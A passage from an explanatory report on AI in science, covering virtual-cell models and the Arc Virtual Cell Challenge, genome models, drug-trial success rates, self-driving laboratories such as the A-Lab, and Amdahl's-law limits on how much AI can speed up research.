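The first and last steps hold because the simulator's error never exceeds ε, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score. Relying on the simulator therefore lowers quality by at most 2ε. If the simulator always predicts plasma position to within 1 cm, the chosen controller is at most 2 cm worse than the best one.

The guarantee depends on the simulator's largest error, not its average. Underrating a design does less harm than overrating one, because the only loss is a missed opportunity. The guarantee also covers only what the simulator measures, so even a perfect calculation of a crystal's energy would not show whether the crystal is useful.

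Degrave and colleagues couldn't make their fusion simulator accurate everywhere, so they kept the optimiser away from conditions where they knew the simulator was wrong. This works only when people know where the errors are. For new crystals and molecular machines they mostly don't, and they can find out only by building and testing some of the designs the optimiser ranks highest. A simulator can replace most other experiments if its error is small in the region the optimiser will search.

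## Why has cell biology been harder?

Biologists have no simulator that can replace an experiment on living cells. Several groups are therefore training "virtual cells", AI models meant to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a changed gene. In 2025 the best-known models did no better than simple averages. By December 2026 one model clearly beat them, but it still missed about half of what a perfect model could predict.

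### What the models predict, and from what data

An ideal virtual cell would predict whether a treated cell grows, dies or turns into another type of cell. Current models are mostly limited to predicting which genes become more or less active. Cells make RNA copies of active genes, so biologists measure a gene's activity by counting its RNA. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and a prediction is a list of their activity levels.

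The usual training data come from an experiment called Perturb-seq:

1. Biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each cell, with different genes for different cells in the same dish.
2. They separate the cells and label each one's RNA with its own barcode.
3. A sequencing machine reads the RNA, along with a tag that identifies the gene they turned down.
4. They compare these cells with untreated ones.

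Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after a change. The common droplet-based method also captures only 5–20% of the RNA, according to 虎嗅网's *计算生物学大咖Aviv Regev* (2026). If a cell contains three RNA copies of a gene and the method has a 10% chance of catching each, the gene will appear inactive 73% of the time.

Biologists reduce this noise by averaging over many cells, which is expensive. At 1,000 cells per gene, testing all 20,000 genes in one type of cell takes 20 million cells. If each cell cost ten cents to measure, an illustrative figure, the experiment would cost $2 million. Testing every pair of genes would cost about $20 billion and would still cover only one type of cell under one set of conditions. A model that could predict most of these results would save a great deal of money.

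### Deep learning against simple arithmetic

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on a large, general dataset (here, RNA measurements from millions of cells) and then adapt to particular tasks.

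The first task was to predict the effect of increasing the activity of two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this five times with different random splits of the pairs.

All seven models made substantially larger errors than a baseline that just combines the separate effects of turning up each gene. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that doing both will multiply it by six.

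The baseline can't predict interactions, where two genes together have a surprising effect, so deep learning might still have been useful for finding them. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions out of 124,000 possible ones. But none of the models identified them better than a second baseline, which predicted that the cell would not change.

In the other main task, the models had to predict the effects of changing a gene that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average response in the training data. This average is hard to beat because many different changes set off the same general reactions, such as a stress response. On *Systema*, a benchmark covering ten datasets, simple averages also did about as well as established models.

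Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, and results in this field depend on the choice of score. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out".

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, started an annual contest in 2025 to do for cells what CASP did for proteins. Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Entrants received some of the results and had to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams took part.

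Arc used three scores. The first was the average error in the predicted gene activity. The second measured whether a prediction was closer to the true effect of the right gene than to the effects of other genes. The third compared the predicted list of significantly changed genes with the true list. On each score, an entry earned points for improving on the average response in the training data and got zero if it did worse.

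Lapierre explains in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* how entrants exploited the second score. Suppose turning down gene A raises another gene's activity by 1 unit, and turning down gene B raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 1 for gene A is perfect, and it is 0.9 units closer to A's true effect than to B's. But a prediction of 10 is also 0.9 units closer to A's effect, so it scores just as well. Exaggerating could therefore raise the second score. It ruined the first score, but most entries were already getting zero on that and couldn't go lower.

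In the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, the winning model's average error was more than 37 times the baseline's, yet it was the lowest in the top ten. One leading entry was called "Leaderboard Hacker". In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics reports that random data, after some mathematical transformations, could sometimes outscore the top models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though biologists had designed the verifier with care.

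Much of what the models had to predict for the third score was noise, since even real cells predicted each other poorly. Lapierre, who entered the contest, split the real cells for each gene into two halves and used one half to predict the other, which scored only about 39%.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". During the contest, the organisers added a prize based on seven scores, and a team from the biotechnology company Altos Labs won it. Simple methods also did well. One entrant, Lapierre, tried several deep-learning designs, but a standard statistical regression beat them all and came 38th.

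The 2026 round was harder because entrants had to predict responses in cell lines for which they saw only untreated cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). This is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare types and some diseased cells, are difficult or impossible to experiment on. Arc also increased the number of scores to six.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.44. The next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.34. The leading teams looked up what happened when other scientists turned down the same gene in a different type of cell, then adjusted that result to the new cell. They could do this because public data from a single leukaemia cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes.

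The models had learned what cells have in common, but they adjusted too little for the differences between cell lines. In Arc's analysis of ten leading models, the predicted responses of different cell lines to the same change had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The models also predicted too many effects. Turning down one gene typically causes significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but the median prediction from Illumina's model was about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

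### Have newer models passed the baselines?

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and its university partners released CellGemma, a language model trained on more than 564 million cells. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) compared it with eight other methods in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, using 32 settings that included unfamiliar drugs, genes and cell types. Repeated experiments don't agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can predict their results. CellGemma achieved 49% of that limit, while predicting the average response achieved 33% and the best earlier model of similar breadth achieved 31%.

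Part of the improvement may be because CellGemma's developers subtracted the average response from the training data, so that the model would mainly learn what is unusual about each case. This addresses the weakness that Arc found in the 2026 entries. But the score is a correlation, so it reflects whether the pattern of changes is right more than whether their size is.

Beating an average is also a lower standard than beating experts, which AI has done in forecasting storm tracks. Biologists who want to know how thousands of genes will respond run an experiment rather than guess, and no virtual cell can yet replace that experiment.

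### Genome models

AI has had more success with DNA itself. Evo 2, a genome language model from the Arc Institute and partners, has 40 billion adjustable numbers. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. Natural selection removes many harmful mutations, so a mutation to which Evo 2 assigns a very low probability may well be harmful. Genomes therefore hold evidence from billions of years of natural selection, which biologists can collect cheaply by sequencing.

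DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on laboratory measurements as well as DNA sequences. Given a stretch of DNA, the model predicts thousands of measurable properties, such as how active the genes are, and can estimate how changing one letter would affect them.

Larger models have not always performed better. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leaders on a standard benchmark. Both models use comparisons between related species, much as AlphaFold 2 did. Their success suggests that giving a model the right evolutionary information can matter more than making it 200 times larger.

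Genome models can't replace virtual cells, however. A neuron and a liver cell from the same person have almost identical DNA but respond very differently to the same drug. To predict the difference, a model also needs the cell's current state as input, and evolution has left no record of how cells in each state react to drugs.

### Possible causes

The most obvious explanation is too little data. Counting cells overstates the size of the datasets, because 1,000 cells with the same gene turned down provide only one reliable answer. CellGemma's developers adapted it to the task with data on 15,905 genetic changes, drugs and other treatments. That is far fewer than the 170,000 or so structures available for protein folding, although some of the treatments were tested in many cell lines. Illumina's large lead in 2026 also suggests that more data would help. Illumina (2026) credits the win to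 its Billion Cell Atlas, a private collection covering more than 200 cell lines. But FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second using only public data.

The kind of data seems to matter at least as much. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on measurements of ordinary cells helped only slightly, whereas training on data from deliberately altered cells of another cell line helped consistently. In ordinary cells, two genes may be active together because one controls the other or because a third controls both, and only an experiment that changes one of the two can distinguish these cases. Most datasets also record RNA at a single moment, so they don't show how a response develops or what happens to the cell's proteins.

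Datasets are hard to combine because of batch effects, which are differences caused by how a laboratory ran an experiment. If one laboratory studied only gene A and another only gene B, a model can't separate the effects of the genes from those of the laboratories. FlowState combined 222 datasets from 128 studies, which used different methods and even different names for genes. The team spent much of its effort making the datasets comparable. For protein researchers, the Protein Data Bank's curators did most of this work.

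Lapierre thinks the field also lacks an agreed target. By the time CASP began, researchers agreed that a good prediction put the atoms in the right places. A predicted list of changed genes is less clearly valuable, because cells can reach the same state by different routes. A prediction could get many genes wrong and still be right about whether the cell survives.

Finally, nobody can calculate a cell's behaviour from physics. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, while the largest structures in OMol25, the chemistry dataset, have 350. Some researchers instead simulate a cell's known processes. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues did this for one of the simplest bacteria, which has 525 genes, and needed data from more than 900 publications.

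The shortage of comparable experiments on altered cells best explains why cell biology has been harder, though the evidence from cells doesn't cleanly separate its effect from those of other causes. It explains why the leading teams borrowed results from other cell lines, and why their predictions failed where the cell lines differed. The lack of a simulator can't be the whole explanation, since AlphaFold 2 succeeded without one.

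### Drugs and the quality of laboratory tests

Even a perfect virtual cell would not show whether a drug helps patients. The final check is a clinical trial, and about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. Before trials, drug companies depend on cheaper tests in cells and animals.

Between 1950 and 2010, chemistry and biology became far more efficient, but the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Scannell and Bosley, whose model of drug discovery resembles the best-of-N formula, argue that companies became much faster at testing compounds while the tests became worse at predicting what happens in patients.

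The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds with a check that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in patients. The best-scoring compound will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the company needs to test more than 20,000 compounds to find one as good. The company might not notice the fall, because measuring the correlation requires results from many clinical trials.

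Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests got worse because good tests lead to good drugs, which reduce the need for further work on a disease. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in a dish will often kill them in a patient, so researchers found many antibiotics quickly. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's, tend to be those with poor tests. This explanation is a hypothesis, whereas the effect of a lower correlation follows from the mathematics.

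An AI that designs compounds faster mostly increases the number of candidates. To improve the correlation, it would have to predict what happens in people, and the best data for learning this come from the trials themselves. These are slow, as figures from the industry group BIO for 2011–2020 show:

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Drugs that advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough to continue? | 2.3 years | 52% |
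| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify approval? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four percentages gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of approval, after an average of 10.5 years.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues made an early count of how AI-discovered drugs had done in clinical trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Part of that gap may come from differences in how their count and the one behind the usual rate treat drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. If AI made no difference in phase 2, a result at least that good would occur about a third of the time.

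Better results in phase 1 but ordinary results in phase 2 would be consistent with the data AI has to learn from. Chemists can measure many of the properties that make a molecule safe, such as whether it breaks down into something toxic, and can train models on the results. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps with the disease, and there is much less data on that. If AI raised phase 1 success to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 8% to only about 13%.

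One AI-discovered drug has produced an encouraging result in phase 2. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine reported a trial of rentosertib, its drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped choose the target protein and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could manage 20 millilitres less. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided into four groups, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

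### Larger datasets and better tools

Optimists reply that the missing data are now arriving. In 2023 a model called GEARS was tested on two standard Perturb-seq datasets with just over 170,000 cells each. By 2026 the drug company Xaira had trained its virtual cell on more than 37 million cells, and the Arc Institute was working with two equipment makers to expand its public atlas beyond 300 million. Newer tools can measure a cell's RNA and proteins together or map gene activity inside intact tissue. Others, still in development, would make cells record their own changes over time.

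Virtual cells can already help biologists decide which experiments to run first. Wang and colleagues, for example, used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for any that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. When they tested some of the suggested compounds in the laboratory, several helped the immune cells kill more of the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

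More data of this kind should make virtual cells better at predicting laboratory results. But if results in a cell line poorly predict results in patients, a model that predicts the cell line perfectly will do no better. Measurements from intact human tissue may improve predictions about patients, and drug developers will learn by how much when drugs chosen using those measurements reach phase 2 trials.

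## Can the missing data, tests and laboratories be built on purpose?

Biologists took almost fifty years to fill the archive that AlphaFold 2 learned from, and a field that wants a similar archive today would have to build it much faster. The cheapest option is to gather existing measurements. Blind tests are also cheap in fields whose laboratories produce new answers anyway. Making new measurements at scale costs far more, and the robotic laboratories that might lower the price still need people to check their results.

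### Planned datasets and accidental ones

Kristin Persson, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues launched the Materials Project in 2011, with US government funding, to calculate the properties of known inorganic crystals and publish the results for free. They could plan this dataset because chemists already had a list of the crystals and the work needed only computers. Running the same kind of density functional theory (DFT) calculation on every crystal also made the entries comparable. But the entries share DFT's weaknesses, including its neglect of disorder, which later caused problems for a laboratory that relied on them.

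gnomAD, a catalogue of human genetic variation, grew out of one research group's needs. Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist then at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, wanted to know which of a patient's many rare genetic variants might be causing a disease. A variant that turns up in plenty of people without the disease is probably harmless, so his group needed DNA sequences from as many people as possible. Other researchers had already sequenced tens of thousands of people to study diabetes, heart disease and other conditions. MacArthur's group persuaded them to share, then reprocessed the raw data with a single method, so that differences between laboratories wouldn't look like differences between people. The first release, in 2014, covered about 60,000 people. By 2023 gnomAD covered about 800,000.

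gnomAD was cheap for its size because other people's grants had paid for the sequencing. But anyone who builds a dataset this way has to accept what others chose to measure. gnomAD, for example, contains far more people of European descent than of any other ancestry.

### The fusion data stocktake

Fusion researchers have a similar opportunity, since decades of their measurements are unused. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) interviewed 25 fusion experts for *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, a Google DeepMind essay. In a data stocktake, they ask a field's experts what AI could do for them, what data it would need, and which projects a funder could complete within one or two years.

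The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire, ran for 40 years and closed in 2023. Most of its data is raw, and one expert called the data a "stranded asset". Before an AI can learn much from such data, somebody has to correct for faulty sensors and mark important events, such as the moment the plasma became unstable. Researchers therefore rely on small, well-checked datasets, some with only a few hundred or a few thousand test runs. The runs also tend to be similar, because experiments are so expensive that scientists prefer ones they expect to succeed. The datasets therefore contain too few examples of the behaviour engineers most want an AI to prevent.

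Some of the information an AI needs is recorded only in logbooks. If a broken part caused a strange reading, a handwritten note may be the only evidence that the reading wasn't a real physical effect.

Griffin and colleagues propose eight projects. One would publish data from MAST-U, a British tokamak that is still running, and would need at least five data engineers for two years. At an illustrative £100,000 per engineer per year, that would cost at least £1 million. Another would release at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028. The main obstacle to that release is permission, because all of JET's original European partners may have to agree. Policies differ even between the original MAST, whose funder has strong open-data requirements, and MAST-U, which is funded by a government department that does not have the same policy.

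The experts disagreed about whether the old data is worth the effort. Some would rather accept its loss and make sure that future experiments record data in a form AI can use.

### Who would do the work?

Scientists have little personal reason to prepare data for others. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) argues that universities undervalue this work when they hire and promote people, even though a good dataset can stay useful for decades while most AI models are soon out of date. The work is also slow. *Data and AI for science* (Norori, Albornoz and McBride, 2025) cites a finding that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time cleaning and preparing data. Fusion physicists are under pressure to move on to the next experiment instead of checking the last one, and some keep their data private because they fear others will criticise its gaps.

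Journals solved part of the missing-data problem for protein structures by refusing to publish papers unless the structures were deposited in a public database. Such a rule only helps when scientists are already making the measurements.

One answer is the focused research organisation, an idea that Adam Marblestone, Samuel Rodriques and others began promoting around 2020. It is a temporary nonprofit that hires scientists and engineers to build one dataset or tool, typically over about five years and for tens of millions of dollars. The staff don't need to sell anything or publish papers to keep their jobs, so they can work on something too large for a university group and too hard for a company to profit from.

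The Lean FRO, which started in 2023, maintains and improves the proof checker behind the mathematical results of 2026. It only partly tests the idea, because Lean was already ten years old and volunteers had built much of its library. The Lean FRO is therefore better evidence that such an organisation can maintain a successful tool than that one can create a missing dataset. A dataset also needs curators after the five years are over, as the Protein Data Bank still does.

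### What a field needs for its own CASP

Channing and Ghosh credit CASP with defining a clear problem and judging every entry consistently, which drew a research community to the problem. To copy CASP, a field needs a steady supply of unpublished answers and a score that its researchers accept.

Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests in which entrants receive a diagram of an organic molecule and predict how copies of it will pack together in a crystal. Drug companies care about the packing because it affects how well a pill dissolves. The tests are possible because chemists measure new crystals all the time and can hold back a few structures until the test is over, and because a computer can check a prediction by laying it over the measured crystal. In the 2007 round, one team correctly predicted all four crystals.

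The first Virtual Cell Challenge had neither advantage. No laboratories were about to publish suitable results, so the Arc Institute had to pay for its own measurements. There was also no agreement on what a good prediction is, and the challenge's scores rewarded exaggerated predictions.

Griffin and colleagues want a contest for predicting plasma disruptions, the sudden failures that end many fusion experiments and can damage the machine. AI models already do well on past disruptions, but it is unclear whether they can predict future ones on more powerful machines. Upcoming experiments would supply unpublished results for scoring the predictions, and funders could pay for extra runs to create hard cases. The score would need to reward early warnings, since a correct prediction is useless if it comes too late to save the plasma.

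### How a self-driving laboratory works

When the data doesn't exist, somebody has to run experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots do the physical work and software uses each result to choose what to try next. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which Ceder runs. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its experimental loop:

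1. The team picks a target, a crystal that DFT predicts to be stable.
2. Models trained on published papers suggest up to five recipes, based on how chemists made similar materials, and a temperature for each.
3. Robots weigh and mix the powders and put them in a furnace.
4. Robots grind up the cooled product and measure it with X-rays.
5. Software works out from the X-ray pattern which crystals the sample contains.
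6. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, another program suggests a new recipe, and the loop starts again.

The program in step 6 records which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe would fail in the same way as an earlier one, the laboratory can skip it, which sometimes removes up to 80% of the possible recipes.

In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, figures later corrected to 36 out of 57. The lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. Recipes based on earlier papers produced 30 of the 36 materials. The program in step 6 found better recipes for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing.

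The A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Two of these targets formed when people reground samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, steps that weren't among the A-Lab's options. Three other failures probably came from errors in the DFT calculations. In one case, a poor setting for the element ytterbium in the Materials Project had made a target look stable when it probably isn't.

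### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

Step 5 caused the dispute. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks, which chemists use to identify the crystal. But different kinds of crystal can produce nearly identical patterns, and a sample may contain several kinds at once.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each claimed material and concluded that none were new. In their view, the A-Lab's software had misidentified most of them. About two thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share the same positions at random. For example, ordinary salt with some potassium scattered through it is not a new material, though a crystal in which sodium and potassium alternated in a fixed order might be. When the two elements have similar numbers of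 electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues add that chemists have to check whether known materials could explain an X-ray pattern equally well, not just whether the hoped-for material fits it.

The A-Lab team gave up its claim of novelty, explaining in an *Author Correction* that it had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the materials and finding the results for four others inconclusive.

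The two sides are now closer than they first appear, because the A-Lab team counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that definition, the A-Lab is good at making requested materials, but it has not shown that it can discover new ones. Its mistakes came from the verifier, not the robots, and if nobody had checked the results by hand, they could have entered the data that the next AI learns from.

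The same mistake happened with Microsoft's AI system MatterGen. It proposed a new ordered crystal of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the chemists who tried to make it got a disordered one. Juelsholt (2025) uses this case in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* to argue that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

### What has changed since

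The Berkeley team has since built a second A-Lab inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, for materials that air would ruin. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solid materials that lithium can move through easily, which might improve batteries. They measured each sample's structure and how well it conducted, so they tested for a useful property as well as for whether a crystal existed.

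AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 chose most of the experiments. One agent looked for surprising results and suggested explanations to test, while another looked for patterns across many samples. The laboratory made 352 samples. Of the samples chosen by the agents, 1 of the first 75 was both pure and a good conductor, compared with 4 of the last 75. The agents may have improved, but five successes are too few to tell. Even without any improvement, a split favoring the later samples at least this strongly would occur about 18% of the time.

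Each sample takes little more than an hour of robot time but an average of 21 hours of heating. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, the laboratory can make at most about 14 samples a day. People still seal the samples for X-ray measurement and carry them to the machine. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated everything, but preferred to keep the system cheaper, sturdier and more flexible.

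### How much can newer laboratories do?

The most detailed figures from a company come from Ginkgo Bioworks, which rents out a robotic laboratory in Boston. Ginkgo and OpenAI let GPT-5 look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells, using a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed and tested 29,527 mixtures over six months. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture has made. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design. Only two of the 480 trays that GPT-5 designed had serious mistakes. In one of them, a unit conversion error left every mixture with nothing but sugar.

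The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the changes came too close together to separate their effects, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the saving applies to one protein so far. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made only six in amounts that a standard test could detect.

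Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, works on a much larger scale. It treats cells in tiny wells and then photographs them. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

| Laboratory | One experiment | Experiments per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | Bake and identify a powder | About 21 | Published, later corrected |
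| Sealed A-Lab, 2026 | Bake a powder and measure how well it conducts | At most 14 | Published, calculated from furnace times |
| Ginkgo and OpenAI | Mix ingredients and measure a glowing protein | About 160 | The companies' own paper |
| Recursion | Treat and photograph cells in one well | Up to about 310,000 | Company figure for capacity |

The differences come more from the experiments than from the quality of the AI. Recursion's experiments are fast because a camera takes the measurements, but a photograph of cells is only indirect evidence about whether a drug will help a patient. Ginkgo directly measured what it wanted to improve, which by the best-of-N formula can help more than thousands of extra experiments.

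Other companies have offered less evidence. Lila Sciences says it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading effort cost, but Scientific American notes that this comes from the company's own case study. Periodic Labs launched in 2025 with $300 million, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. The company promised large amounts of data that exist nowhere else, including the failed experiments that scientists rarely publish, in a launch statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). Those failures would be valuable for training AI, but the company plans to keep its data private, so other researchers may not benefit as they did from the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind is also investing in automated laboratories. In December 2025 it agreed to work with the British government on new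 materials and fusion, according to Kahn's *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (2025).

### The validation bottleneck

Faster laboratories matter more as AI produces more ideas. In its July 2026 essay on AI agents, Google DeepMind calls the shortage of ways to test these ideas the "validation bottleneck".

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the agent that Peltz had used. Within two days it offered five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Google confirmed that the agent had not seen the team's work. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had spent years on the problem, and another laboratory would still have had to test the five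 explanations.

The gap between proposing a material and making it is just as clear in materials science. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find insulators that carry heat well, which would help cool computer chips. The best model found an average of four candidates per run that passed computer checks, but across all seven models, only one candidate had a plausible recipe for making it.

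Governments have started to pay for more testing. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories, and Britain has an £81 million centre called the Materials Innovation Factory. The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and AI companies. One of those laboratories opened a $47 million robotic system from Ginkgo in December 2025 as part of the mission. In October 2026 the department announced more projects, including one on catalysts led by another national laboratory, SLAC (2026).

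These sums are small next to the cost of the archive behind AlphaFold. At $100,000 per protein structure, $100 million would buy 1,000 structures, and the Protein Data Bank held nearly 200,000 by 2022. At ten cents per cell, the same money would pay for turning down every human gene, one at a time, in 50 cell types. Automation could lower these prices only up to a point. Smith and colleagues found that in a laboratory like Ginkgo's, most of the cost is already chemicals and disposable plastic rather than labor.

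Funders therefore have to choose carefully which data to buy. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery* describes a study of five fields, including self-driving laboratories, that is meant to help them decide. The study's report is due in late 2026. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, worries that tight budgets will push researchers to train AI on whatever data they can already find. He would rather pay for something like the Protein Data Bank for human disease. The first step would be to decide which measurements reflect what happens in patients.

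## Do slow experiments cap what a more capable AI can achieve?

Even in the best-equipped laboratory, researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its human colleagues might therefore only double the speed of research, because nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting. Any further speedup would depend on how many experiments the AI could make unnecessary, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

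### Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a shopping trip on another page of their supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Someone spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast, because choosing groceries would still take an hour.

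Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose scientists spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, so f = 0.5. If an AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. The speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large s becomes.

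The ceiling therefore varies between fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics but only 30% in commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. Those shares would limit the overall speedup to 10 times in mathematics and 1.4 times in aviation.

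In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. On average, 73% of the time went into tasks other than running experiments, so if experiments took as long as before, speeding up everything else could make projects at most about 3.7 times faster. But the 73% includes waiting for journals and ethics committees, which faster thinking alone wouldn't shorten.

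Hebenstreit and colleagues also modelled an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of biological processes that nobody could speed up. If thinking became 100 times faster and the robots worked 25 times faster than people, the project would take 3.6 months instead of 36, and 3 of those months would be spent on the biological processes. Nearly all the experts thought these speed-ups were too optimistic for designing and running experiments.

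The model assumes that scientists keep using today's methods and run the same experiments. People who expect much larger gains reject that assumption. Let k be the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of experiments that have to happen one after another. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/k + f/s)

With f = 0.5, s = 1,000 and k = 5, the speed-up rises from 2 to about 10. With k = 50, it is about 95. If k stays at 5, making the thinking a million times faster instead of a thousand barely changes the result. Two people who agree on how fast AIs will think can therefore still differ tenfold on how fast science will go if they disagree about k. Shortening each experiment has the same effect as running fewer of them.

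The best measurements of k come from software that chooses experiments in materials science and chemistry. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that counted how many experiments such software needed to reach a given result. In the median study, it needed a sixth as many as the comparison method. In one simulated search for better palladium films, the software achieved with 100 experiments what took 10,000 with random choices.

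Most of the studies compared the software with random choices, though, and few with a human expert. A good chemist presumably beats random choice too, so the software's advantage over experts is probably less than sixfold. The software also only picked settings, such as the proportions of several metals, from a range that people had defined.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a science may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five things that could be in short supply or set a limit:

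- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and ethical limits slow some work down.
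- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence would let anyone send a signal faster than light.

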